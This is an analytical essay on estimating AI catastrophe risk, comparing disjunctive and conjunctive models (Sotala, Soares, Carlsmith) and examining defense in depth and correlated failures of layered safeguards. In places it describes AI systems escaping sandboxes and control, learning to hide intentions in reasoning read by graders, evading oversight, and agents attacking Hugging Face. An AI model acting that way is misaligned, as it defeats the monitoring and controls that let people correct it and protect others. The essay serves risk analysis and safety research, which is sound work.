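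Refuting the classic story would therefore not rule out the risk. But Sotala describes only what could happen and gives no probabilities. According to an AI-generated abstract of the chapter, he concludes that the plausibility of each scenario still needs to be evaluated. As late as 2025, Chin found a notable lack of concrete, step-by-step accounts of how AI could get from its present abilities to threatening humanity. It is hard to estimate a route's probability without knowing its steps.

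A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the 2016 posts pointed out that an AI trying to break out must also avoid crashing, corrupting its own memory or running into other ordinary software faults, or else its operators must repair it and switch it back on. Someone replied by asking whether the critic was assuming that only one AGI would ever try, and that nobody would ever release one. Having many attempts or many routes makes it more likely that one succeeds, but how much more likely depends on whether they are independent.

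### What ten routes add up to

Suppose there are ten routes to catastrophe, and each has a 10 percent chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If all ten always happen together, it is 10 percent.

Now suppose all ten routes need the same condition, which has a 20 percent chance of being met. If it is met, each route has a 50 percent chance of happening, independently of the others. Each route still has a 10 percent chance overall, because 0.2 × 0.5 is 0.1. The chance of catastrophe is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰), or just under 20 percent. Adding more routes that need the same condition cannot raise it above 20 percent, because none of them can happen unless the condition is met.

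The table adds a case in which the shared condition has a 90 percent chance of being met and, if it is met, each route has a one in nine chance of happening. Every route in the table has a 10 percent chance of happening overall.

| How the routes are related | Chance of catastrophe | Chance after blocking one route |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 65% | 61% |
| All need a condition with a 90% chance | 62% | 59% |
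| All need a condition with a 20% chance | 20% | 20% |
| Always happen together | 10% | 10% |

Catastrophe is overdetermined in the top two rows because it stays more likely than not even after somebody blocks a route. With the 20 percent condition, blocking one route barely lowers the risk, but catastrophe was already unlikely. Every fix leaves other routes open in both situations, so we cannot tell from that observation which one we are in.

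If the chance of each route stays fixed, a shared condition lowers the total risk but also makes blocking single routes less effective. Halving the risk this way would require blocking seven of the ten routes if they are independent, but nine of the ten if they all depend on the 20 percent condition. Halving the chance of that condition to 10 percent would also halve the risk, and removing the condition would eliminate it.

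The total would be higher than under independence if no two of the ten routes could happen together. The ten chances would then add up without overlap, to 100 percent.

### Conditions that real routes share

Most of Sotala's scenarios require an AGI whose goals conflict with human welfare. If developers learned to give AGIs acceptable goals and always did so, it would matter much less if an AI escaped, a company released it for profit, or officials followed its advice without thinking. But terrorists could still choose harmful goals for an AI of their own, so even this safeguard wouldn't block every route.

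Every AGI route requires AGI to exist, by definition, so preventing anyone from building one would close them all. But that would require the kind of worldwide enforcement that Turchin and colleagues thought politically very difficult. Removing a condition that all the routes share may be harder than blocking several routes separately.

One route can also lead to another. In a scenario that Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many developers build AIs of modest ability whose goals conflict with ours. Each AI has little chance of success but attacks anyway, because another might get ahead of it if it waits. Sotala also suggests that a catastrophe with many survivors could disrupt institutions and make coordination harder, so that the next AI to get out of control does more damage. In such cases, blocking one route early could be worth far more than it appears from the table, because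 it might prevent the later ones too.

A fix for one route can also make another more likely. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, gives control and distribution as the main example. Some dangers are reasons to restrict advanced models to governments and trusted parties, while the danger that a few people gain too much power is a reason to spread AI widely. Suppose there are ten independent routes, each with a 10 percent chance, and restricting access closes one but raises another to 20 percent. The total risk rises slightly, from about 65 percent to 1 − 0.9⁸ × 0.8, or about 66 percent.

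### Soares and the many things that must go right

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares, posting as So8res, argued that ruin is probable because many routes lead to it. He put the chance of ruin from AGI within our lifetimes above 90 percent. He thinks humanity has to hit a small target to survive, though people had told him his view sounded as though humanity would have to hit one to destroy itself.

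He names about fifteen things that have to go right, in three areas. There has to be a way to use an early AGI to stop others from destroying the world, and a leading organisation has to know of it and have time to carry it out. Researchers have to notice every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it, often without an AGI to study. Inside the organisation, managers have to tell real solutions from false ones under great pressure, and nobody can leak the technology. If survival needs all of these, failing at any one is enough for ruin.

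If survival depends on meeting many requirements, it can be unlikely even when each one looks achievable. If there are fifteen requirements, each with an independent 80 percent chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all is 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5 percent. Guaranteeing one of them would raise that only to 4.4 percent, so catastrophe would be overdetermined even though no single failure was likely.

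Soares anticipates and accepts the objection that these chances aren't independent. A society that is good at solving one of the problems is probably good at solving others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that humanity is competent enough to meet every requirement, and that otherwise each has a 75 percent chance of going right. Each of the fifteen requirements still has an 80 percent chance overall, but the chance of survival is now 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75¹⁵, or 21 percent. A list of thirty requirements would reduce it only to 20 percent, because a competent humanity would meet those as well. Soares likewise says that listing more problems cannot push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

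In this example, anyone who puts ruin above 90 percent has to put the chance of a competent humanity below 10 percent. The estimate depends much more on this one judgement than on the length of the list. Soares says the only known factor that could overturn his conclusion is a rapid improvement in humanity's competence about AGI, which he thinks is unlikely. He cites the American government's early response to COVID-19, when, by his account, it banned private testing and told people not to use protective equipment. A few examples of incompetence like these cannot justify a figure as precise as 90 percent.

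Some of the requirements can also replace one another. Soares acknowledges that a very good technical solution might make careful management or worldwide coordination unnecessary. Survival then doesn't depend on meeting every requirement, which is a second reason why multiplying together the chances of meeting each one overstates the probability of ruin.

A commenter called titotal pointed out that Soares's list of what people must do to avoid losing control of an AGI omits a premise, that an early AGI would defeat humanity if they did lose control. In the example with a 21 percent chance of survival, a 50 percent chance that people could stop such an AGI would cut the chance of ruin from 79 to about 40 percent. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human reasoning is poor compared with what machines could achieve. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed some 2,500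 years of human thought about the board game Go after playing against itself for about 72 hours. He called this a strong hint and not a proof, which seems right, since an AI trying to defeat humanity could not practise the whole conflict millions of times.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The opposing way to model the risk is conjunctive, which means that several things have to go wrong together. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke one version of the danger into six premises, all of which have to be true by 2070:

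1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what they could do with power over people.
2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways and cause great damage, for example more than $1 trillion in total.
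5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be.

Carlsmith multiplied his estimates for the premises and got about 5 percent. The product can be this low even when each premise is more likely than not. For example, six premises with a 60 percent chance each would give 0.6⁶, or about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

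Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, so if his estimates are correct, multiplying them accounts for any dependence between the premises. But someone asked to suppose that AIs have already done a trillion dollars of damage may not raise their estimate of the chance of a complete loss of control as much as they should. Carlsmith mentions this bias, and he also warns that people are reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, so adding premises tends to lower the final probability.

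If his six premises covered every case, catastrophe would be the opposite of overdetermined, because making any one of them false would prevent it. But he says his figure is a lower bound, since somebody might, for instance, build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. His definition of catastrophe is also narrower than Sotala's, since an AI that killed fifty million people before others stopped it would not satisfy the fifth premise.

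A risk can be partly conjunctive and partly disjunctive. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Carlsmith and Soares as its two examples and calls both approaches simplifications. A disaster might happen if two conditions are both met, or if a third is met without them. The ten routes that share a condition also have a mixed structure, since catastrophe requires that condition and at least one of the routes.

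### What Soares replied

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, objected that the number of steps in Carlsmith's argument had helped to determine its answer. Someone who tries to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability of around 50 percent, so three steps give 12.5 percent and six give about 1.6 percent, whatever the subject. Soares calls this the multi-stage fallacy. Soares's own estimates for a three-step version of the argument were 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent.

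He also tested himself by quickly choosing numbers for the six-step version. He got 69 percent, although the two versions were meant to describe the same risk. He took the difference as a sign that he hadn't fully escaped the fallacy either.

Carlsmith had also restated his argument in terms of humanity surviving, but Soares did not think this helped. The restated argument let humanity survive in any of several ways, so moderate uncertainty about each one made survival look very likely. Soares wanted to compare it with an argument in which survival requires several things together. For example, humanity might need at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and competent researchers who take the problem seriously. Soares gave these illustrative chances of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which make survival 22.5 percent likely and catastrophe 77.5 percent likely, even though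 the uncertainty about each one looks reasonable.

Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive even if not all three held. If it had a 20 percent chance of surviving in those cases, its total chance of survival would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.2, or 38 percent. The product in the survival argument is therefore a lower bound on survival, just as Carlsmith's product is a lower bound on catastrophe. Together, a 5 percent minimum for catastrophe and a 22.5 percent minimum for survival allow any chance of catastrophe from 5 to 77.5 percent. The two arguments can therefore both be sound, though they seem to contradict each other, and the disagreement is about the cases that neither covers.

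Carlsmith also denied that breaking an argument into steps is always a mistake. In his replies to Soares, he gave the example of somebody winning the lottery and soon afterwards being struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, which really does require several unlikely events. He thinks a good argument should divide the question where the real uncertainties lie, and treat any cause shared by several steps as a step of its own. For example, a forecaster asking whether Donald Trump would win a nomination should consider separately whether he was an unusually effective campaigner, because that would affect every stage of the contest.

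For AI, Carlsmith suggested that fast progress and general incompetence could link the premises. He saw less connection between how hard it is to give AIs the right goals and how soon those AIs arrive. He also doubted that cases outside his six premises accounted for close to half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If he is right, most of the gap between 5 and 77 percent comes from different estimates of the premises rather than from leaving those cases out.

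One of these differences concerns how people would respond to an early disaster. Soares predicted that governments would not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though COVID-19 had cost around ten trillion dollars. He expected them to waste any warning from AI in the same way. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but noted that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were much smaller disasters and led to strong reactions against nuclear power. Carlsmith would expect research bans and intense international coordination if an AI crashed the financial system and killed fifty million people before being stopped. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but thought an AI that could do that much harm could probably kill everyone, so there would be no such warning.

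Both men are reasoning here about how humanity responds to early failures, because a good response would make many routes less likely at once and a bad one would make many more likely. Evidence about how governments and companies respond to serious AI failures would bear directly on the matter, but listing more routes would not settle it.

### The survey as a list of ways to succeed

In the LessWrong discussion, someone, apparently Sotala himself, suggested reading the survey's proposed responses as separate ways for AI to go right. Ten such responses, each with an independent 10 percent chance of making humanity safe, would give a 65 percent chance that at least one succeeds, by the same arithmetic that made catastrophe look likely.

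The list of routes is more convincing than the list of proposals, though, because a catastrophe needs only one completed route, while even a successful proposal must deal with every route to be enough for safety on its own. Few of the survey's proposals could do that.

People might still be able to assemble a solution from the proposals in the survey. The eight that Sotala and Yampolskiy considered promising or important can be combined in 255 ways, counting each proposal on its own. That count is no better evidence of safety than Sotala's 324 combinations are of danger, because it doesn't show how many of the combinations would work.

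## From incomplete safeguards to defense in depth

If no single safeguard blocks every route to catastrophe, blocking them all requires several. Sotala and Yampolskiy drew this conclusion when they suggested pursuing several proposals at once. They hoped for one solution, or a combination, that would work in both a fast takeoff and a slow one.

A slow takeoff leaves more time to correct mistakes, but it may produce many competing AGIs, and those least constrained by human values may prevail. A takeoff could also begin slowly and then speed up. If human work is the only thing limiting the pace of development, automating half of that work doubles the pace, which may not alarm anyone, but automating 99 percent of it makes development a hundred times as fast. Safeguards that suit only a slow takeoff could then fail after years of apparent success.

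Some of the survey's proposals would also work better together. Motivational weaknesses could make an AGI easier to confine, and confinement might keep early AGIs safe while researchers use them to develop more capable ones. Uploading would reduce AGIs' head start over people, giving other responses a better chance. Formal verification could protect the goals of a value-learning AGI as it improves itself. Sotala and Yampolskiy relied on reasoning alone to predict these benefits, since nobody could test the combinations on an AGI.

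### The Swiss cheese model

James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents, compared an organisation's layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, with the holes as weaknesses. A hazard causes an accident only when the holes in all the slices line up.

The holes in safeguards open, close and move, unlike those in real cheese. Some come from what people do at the time, such as a nurse picking up the wrong bottle. Others come from earlier decisions by designers and managers, such as selling two drugs in identical bottles, and may go unnoticed for years.

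In this model, a hole in every slice is normal and not alarming in itself. But showing the layers as a single stack implies that every layer guards against every hazard, which is often false.

### Coverage and redundancy

A lock on the door and bars on the window provide coverage, because each guards a different route into the house. Adding a bolt to the door provides redundancy, because a burglar there has to get past both the lock and the bolt.

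Suppose a lock, a bolt and a set of window bars each fail on one attempt in ten, independently of the others. A burglar at a door with both the lock and the bolt gets in 1 percent of the time. If the door has only the lock, the window has only the bars, and one burglar tries each, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. Multiplying the two failure rates would understate this risk at 1 percent, because no second device protects the door if the lock fails.

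A table of the gaps in each safeguard supports combining safeguards to cover more routes, because it identifies routes that one misses and another might stop. It provides no evidence that two safeguards on the same route fail independently, so it cannot justify multiplying their failure rates.

When the number of safeguard layers is limited, it matters where people put them. The table below assumes that two routes to catastrophe are both attempted, and that there are four layers, each of which independently fails 10 percent of the time.

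| Layers on route A | Layers on route B | A gets through | B gets through | At least one gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1% | 10% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 2 | 1% | 1% | 2% |

Guarding one route much more heavily than another makes sense only if the second is much less likely. In the nine-by-five table drawn from the survey, eight of the nine safeguards do something about harmful goals, but only regulation and human enhancement do anything about developers who loosen constraints under competition. A team that combined confinement, Oracle AI and motivational weaknesses would have three layers of protection against harmful goals, but none that would keep the team from removing those layers under competitive pressure.

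### How correlation weakens redundancy

Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that two layers on the same route fail, and let r be the correlation between their failures. If the failures are independent, r is 0. If the layers always fail together, r is 1. The chance that both fail is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term, p₁p₂, is the joint failure rate if the two layers fail independently. The second term follows from the definition of correlation. If 1 stands for a failure and 0 for a success, the standard deviations of the two layers are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). The correlation is the joint failure rate minus p₁p₂, divided by the product of these standard deviations. Solving for the joint failure rate gives the formula.

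| Correlation | Both fail, if each fails 10% of the time | Both fail, if each fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

If two layers each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both fail together 5.5 percent of the time. The second layer then removes 45 percent of the risk, compared with 90 percent if the failures were independent.

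Correlation between the failures of two layers raises their joint failure rate by a larger factor when the layers are more reliable. Compared with independent failures, a correlation of only 0.1 roughly doubles the joint failure rate if each layer fails 10 percent of the time, but multiplies it elevenfold if each fails 1 percent of the time. Reducing each layer's failure rate from 10 percent to 1 percent would therefore cut the joint failure rate a hundredfold if failures were independent, but only about seventeenfold if the correlation stayed at 0.1.

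Two layers can't fail together more often than the better one fails. If one layer fails 10 percent of the time and the other 1 percent, they fail together at most 1 percent of the time, which limits r to about 0.3. Correlation can also be negative. Two layers that each fail 10 percent of the time never fail together if r is about −0.11. Dung and Mai's comparison is therefore useful for choosing layers, since they look for techniques that fail under different conditions.

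### Who adopted the idea

Defense in depth began as a military strategy, and engineers have since applied it to nuclear reactors, chemical plants, spacecraft and computer networks. In 2022, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* listed it among the principles of general risk analysis that could make AI safer. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) recommended multiple layers of defense, along with audits and strong information security, to reduce the risk of accidents at AI organisations. Its examples of organisational accidents were Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

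Both works take defense in depth from the study of risks and accidents, so its popularity is not evidence that the survey of AGI safeguards persuaded anyone. The survey's finding that the safeguards are incomplete is still a reason to combine several, even if a particular company did so for other reasons.

Google DeepMind proposed two lines of defense against misaligned AI in April 2025. The first uses better training and oversight to try to build a system with acceptable goals. The second uses monitoring and access controls to limit the harm if the system has bad goals anyway. The two lines provide redundancy because both guard against a misaligned system.

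OpenAI has described its layers of safeguards in different ways. *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research safety*, a set of notes on an October 2025 company livestream, lists five, ordered from most internal to the model to most external: value alignment, goal alignment, reliability, adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attacks) and systemic safety. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI named three safeguards that reinforce each other, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Alignment makes harmful actions less likely, security measures limit what a system can reach, and monitoring detects trouble so that people can respond. Monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it watches.

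The number of layers, like the number of routes, depends partly on how someone divides them. Three layers with unrelated weaknesses can protect better than five that share the same weakness.

On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that rely on alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* in The Indian Express. One recommendation is meant to stop training from weakening the monitoring layer. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. If the automated graders that score the model in training can also read this reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that hides its intentions. OpenAI therefore advised developers to keep the reasoning from the graders.

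OpenAI also described safety cases as an "aspirational north star". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for a layered system would have to explain why the layers are unlikely to fail together. OpenAI acknowledged that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power.

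OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) stated the doctrine of defense in depth most directly. The company uses multiple layers of safeguards so that if one fails, others can prevent harm, limit it or alert people. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on monitoring and sandboxes (isolated environments for running code). Alignment and system-level controls become more important as the model gains wider access.

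The safeguards used during training are a clear example of redundancy. To reach the internet, a model would have to escape a sandbox that restricts its privileges, then a virtual machine (a simulated computer), and then get through a perimeter that cuts off the whole cluster. OpenAI tests these barriers, separately and together, by having teams of its strongest models try to break through them.

OpenAI's standard of "reducing dependence on any single safeguard" is easier to meet than the one in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which called for layers that are independent as well as overlapping. If two layers each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both fail together 5.5 percent of the time. That meets OpenAI's standard, but the layers are far from independent. OpenAI's layers also protect mainly against its own models, so they do not close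 the adoption gap.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, apply the Swiss cheese model to humanity as a whole. They start from an argument with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and they describe four ways this could happen. Each is a layer of protection, and each faces its own main difficulty:

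- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent extremely powerful AI. The difficulty is that AI has been improving steadily, with a great deal of money and talent behind it.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research. The whole world would have to agree, although each country and company has an interest in continuing.
- Alignment: powerful AIs have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. But their goals may conflict with ours, because resources are scarce and people will try to control them.
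- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable AIs that want to destroy humanity. The more powerful AIs become, the more reliable these methods have to be.

They define destruction as extinction, a drastic fall in population, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, at any time in the next few thousand years. This definition leaves out many disasters that the survey would count as catastrophes, though they say readers can apply the same method to catastrophes that kill millions.

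To estimate the risk, Cappelen and colleagues take the chance that the first layer fails, multiply it by the chance that the second fails if the first has failed, and continue through all four layers. If each layer has a 50 percent chance of working after the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. The table gives their other examples, and its middle columns show the chance that each layer works.

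| Position | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times lower than the pessimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly write that the optimist's chance of *survival* is 6,561 times higher, but 99.99 percent is only about three times 34.4 percent. They also put the chance of destruction at roughly 24 to 81 percent for someone who thinks each layer has between a 5 and a 25 percent chance of working. The lower end should be 0.75⁴, or about 32 percent.

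Neither slip affects their main conclusion that the risk is significant, for example at least 5 percent. They argue that someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of at most 80 percent must give extremely powerful AI at least a 20 percent chance. To keep the total risk below 5 percent, that person must also give alignment or oversight at least a 75 percent chance of working. This is a useful check on whether an optimist's estimates are consistent, but it doesn't show that the optimist is wrong, and it depends on accepting that none of the layers is very likely to work.

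Each estimate is conditional on the earlier steps, as in Carlsmith's calculation, so the estimates can be multiplied without assuming independence, but they must account for any dependence between steps. Suppose someone thinks oversight has a 50 percent chance of working in general, but only a 20 percent chance against AIs already in conflict with humanity. Cappelen and colleagues accept that such conflict would make oversight harder. Using the 20 percent estimate raises the moderate optimist's figure from 6.25 to 10 percent.

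The multiplication does require each layer to be enough for survival by itself, so Cappelen and colleagues define the layers broadly. A technical plateau, for instance, has to rule out any AI that could destroy humanity, whether on its own or through terrorists. Alignment has to hold for every extremely powerful system, whoever builds it, so a reader who uses the chance that the best laboratory solves alignment for this layer will underestimate the risk. But there may be more than four layers, and a fifth with a 20 percent chance of working would lower the moderate optimist's risk from 6.25 to 5 percent.

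Oversight looks especially weak over a long period. In their preprint, Cappelen and colleagues argue that most safety methods depend on a fallible bottleneck, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and that small risks add up. A risk of 0.1 percent a year, independent from year to year, becomes about 95 percent over three thousand years. AI might help make AI safer, but they expect periods when new abilities advance faster than safety methods, and enough such periods could be fatal. The argument is much weaker for the next thirty years, when the same yearly risk would add up to about 3 percent.

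Rory Svarc defended the chances of alignment against Cappelen and colleagues. In their reply, they doubted that people could deter AIs vastly more powerful than humans. They added that even nation-states pose a serious risk of causing extinction over thousands of years.

### False confidence

Having several safeguards can make people careless. Suppose a laboratory's only safeguard fails in 10 percent of dangerous experiments. The laboratory adds a second, equally reliable safeguard, assumes that the two fail independently, and decides that it can run ten experiments for the risk it used to accept in one. If the assumption is right, the chance that both safeguards fail in at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both fail in 5.5 percent of experiments, and the chance over ten is 1 − 0.945¹⁰, or about 43 percent.

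Cappelen and colleagues expect something like this from AI developers. They think people with reliable oversight would probably use it to create new dangers, because giving up a little control could bring a large increase in power. Zvi Mowshowitz raised a related objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He wrote that the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities, treats ordinary defense in depth as sufficient for "High" threats and probably even for "Critical" ones.

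The best reply is that the laboratory in the example went wrong by relying on an untested assumption to justify more experiments. If it had kept to one experiment, the second safeguard would have lowered its risk from 10 to 5.5 percent. It should therefore keep the safeguard and test how often both fail together before running more experiments. But this advice only suits a laboratory that can wait, and one in a race may prefer the optimistic assumption. OpenAI showed some restraint when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

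A safeguard that works can also raise the risk of a later catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Suppose losing the city would have raised the chance of a lasting ban from 10 to 30 percent, and that humanity's risk of destruction is 20 percent without a ban and zero with one. Saving the city then raises the later risk from 14 to 18 percent.

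Those numbers are only an illustration, and Cappelen and colleagues do not conclude that people should let accidents happen. Preventing an accident certainly saves its victims, but the effect on the chance of a ban is hard to estimate and may be negligible. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that safety advocates prepare to use accidents, including near accidents, to win support for a ban. The attack on Hugging Face fell well short of disaster but still led to modest changes. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and isolated its systems more strictly, though it did not stop building more powerful models.

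## Whether layered safeguards fail independently

To calculate the risk of joint failure, we need to know how strongly the two layers' failures are correlated. Software engineers faced the problem of finding that correlation decades before anyone layered safeguards around a language model.

### Programs by separate authors

In N-version programming, several people write programs from the same specification without consulting each other. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling the slats and flaps on its wings. Swedish railways used a pair for signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the two disagreed. The case for such systems assumed that people who work separately make unrelated mistakes.

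Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

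The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same test.

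About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, several students checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring an angle, and more than one forgot that the angle can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification, which they had revised after an earlier experiment. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had been hardest.

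Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked it, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed their work. They had claimed only that an N-version system may be less reliable than it would be if its versions failed independently, not that extra versions are useless.

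Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. In the million-case trial, at least two programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

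Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 tests for a single program to 131 for a trio. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that accounted for more than half of all the failures. Voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst trios still failed on 419 tests.

### Hard inputs

Programs can fail together even if they were developed independently. Ron and colleagues credit Eckhardt and Lee with the theoretical case against assuming that failures are independent, and Littlewood and Miller with extending it. The main idea is that some inputs are harder than others, so different programs are more likely to fail on the same ones.

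Suppose 90 percent of inputs are easy and no program ever fails on them. On each of the hard inputs, every program has a 10 percent chance of failing, independently of the others. Each program then fails on 1 percent of all inputs, so multiplying the rates would predict that two programs both fail on 0.01 percent. But they both fail on 1 percent of the hard inputs, which is 0.1 percent of all inputs, or ten times the prediction. If one program fails, the input must be hard, so the other program's chance of failing on it is 10 percent rather than 1 percent.

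In general, let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two programs that people write separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the joint failure rate if the programs failed independently. The variance measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. So keeping the programmers apart is not enough to make their programs fail independently.

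Using different methods might do better. If programs developed by methods A and B have failure chances θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), both fail at an average rate of

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble with the same inputs, but it can also be negative. If method A has trouble only with one tenth of the inputs and method B only with a different tenth, the two programs never fail together, which is better than if their failures were independent.

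For AI safeguards, a hard input might be a plan too complicated for any human to follow. A human reviewer would struggle with it, and so would a human judge listening to two AIs debate it. Human review and debate may therefore be less reliable on the same inputs, even though they look like different safeguards.

### The beta factor

A nuclear plant may have several identical backup pumps, and a single flood or maintenance mistake can disable all of them. Nuclear analysts measure this risk with the beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables the identical components. They estimate β from operating records. If 10 of 100 recorded failures of a type of pump had such a common cause, β is 0.1.

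When each of two pumps fails with a small probability p, the chance that both fail is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers common causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p at 1 percent and β at 0.1, the result is about 0.11 percent, eleven times the figure for independent pumps. A third identical pump would lower it only to about 0.10 percent, because a common cause disables all three. If the pumps were independent, the third would cut the risk a hundredfold.

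*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns against applying conclusions about hardware to software. Pumps wear out at different times, which gives some reason to expect them to fail independently, but a design fault in software is present from the start. AI safeguards resemble software in this respect. There is also no record of a hundred failures of safeguards against AGI from which to estimate β, so any value would be a guess.

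### Mistakes that language models share

Evidence on current AI is much easier to get because thousands of models have answered the same test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on about 14,000 from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first set and 60 percent on the second. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13 and 33 percent of the time.

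After adjusting for other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, by about 7 percentage points on the first set and 2 on the second. On the first set, a shared base architecture added about 8 points, and models of similar size also made more similar errors. But more accurate models had more similar errors even when they had different developers and architectures.

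In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that mistakes overlapped more among more capable models. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers.

Some of this agreement may come from the test rather than the models. A tempting wrong answer attracts almost everyone, so random choice is a weak baseline. Errors in the answer key would also exaggerate the trend, because accurate models would all give the right answer and be marked wrong.

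Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for tempting wrong answers by estimating how often other models chose the same one on each question. Across 38 models and ten sets of questions, shared failures were still more common than chance. They also measured how differently the models write by how much space a compression program saves when it compresses two models' texts together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for those that wrote least alike. Differences in the meaning of two models' answers had little effect, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two extremes.

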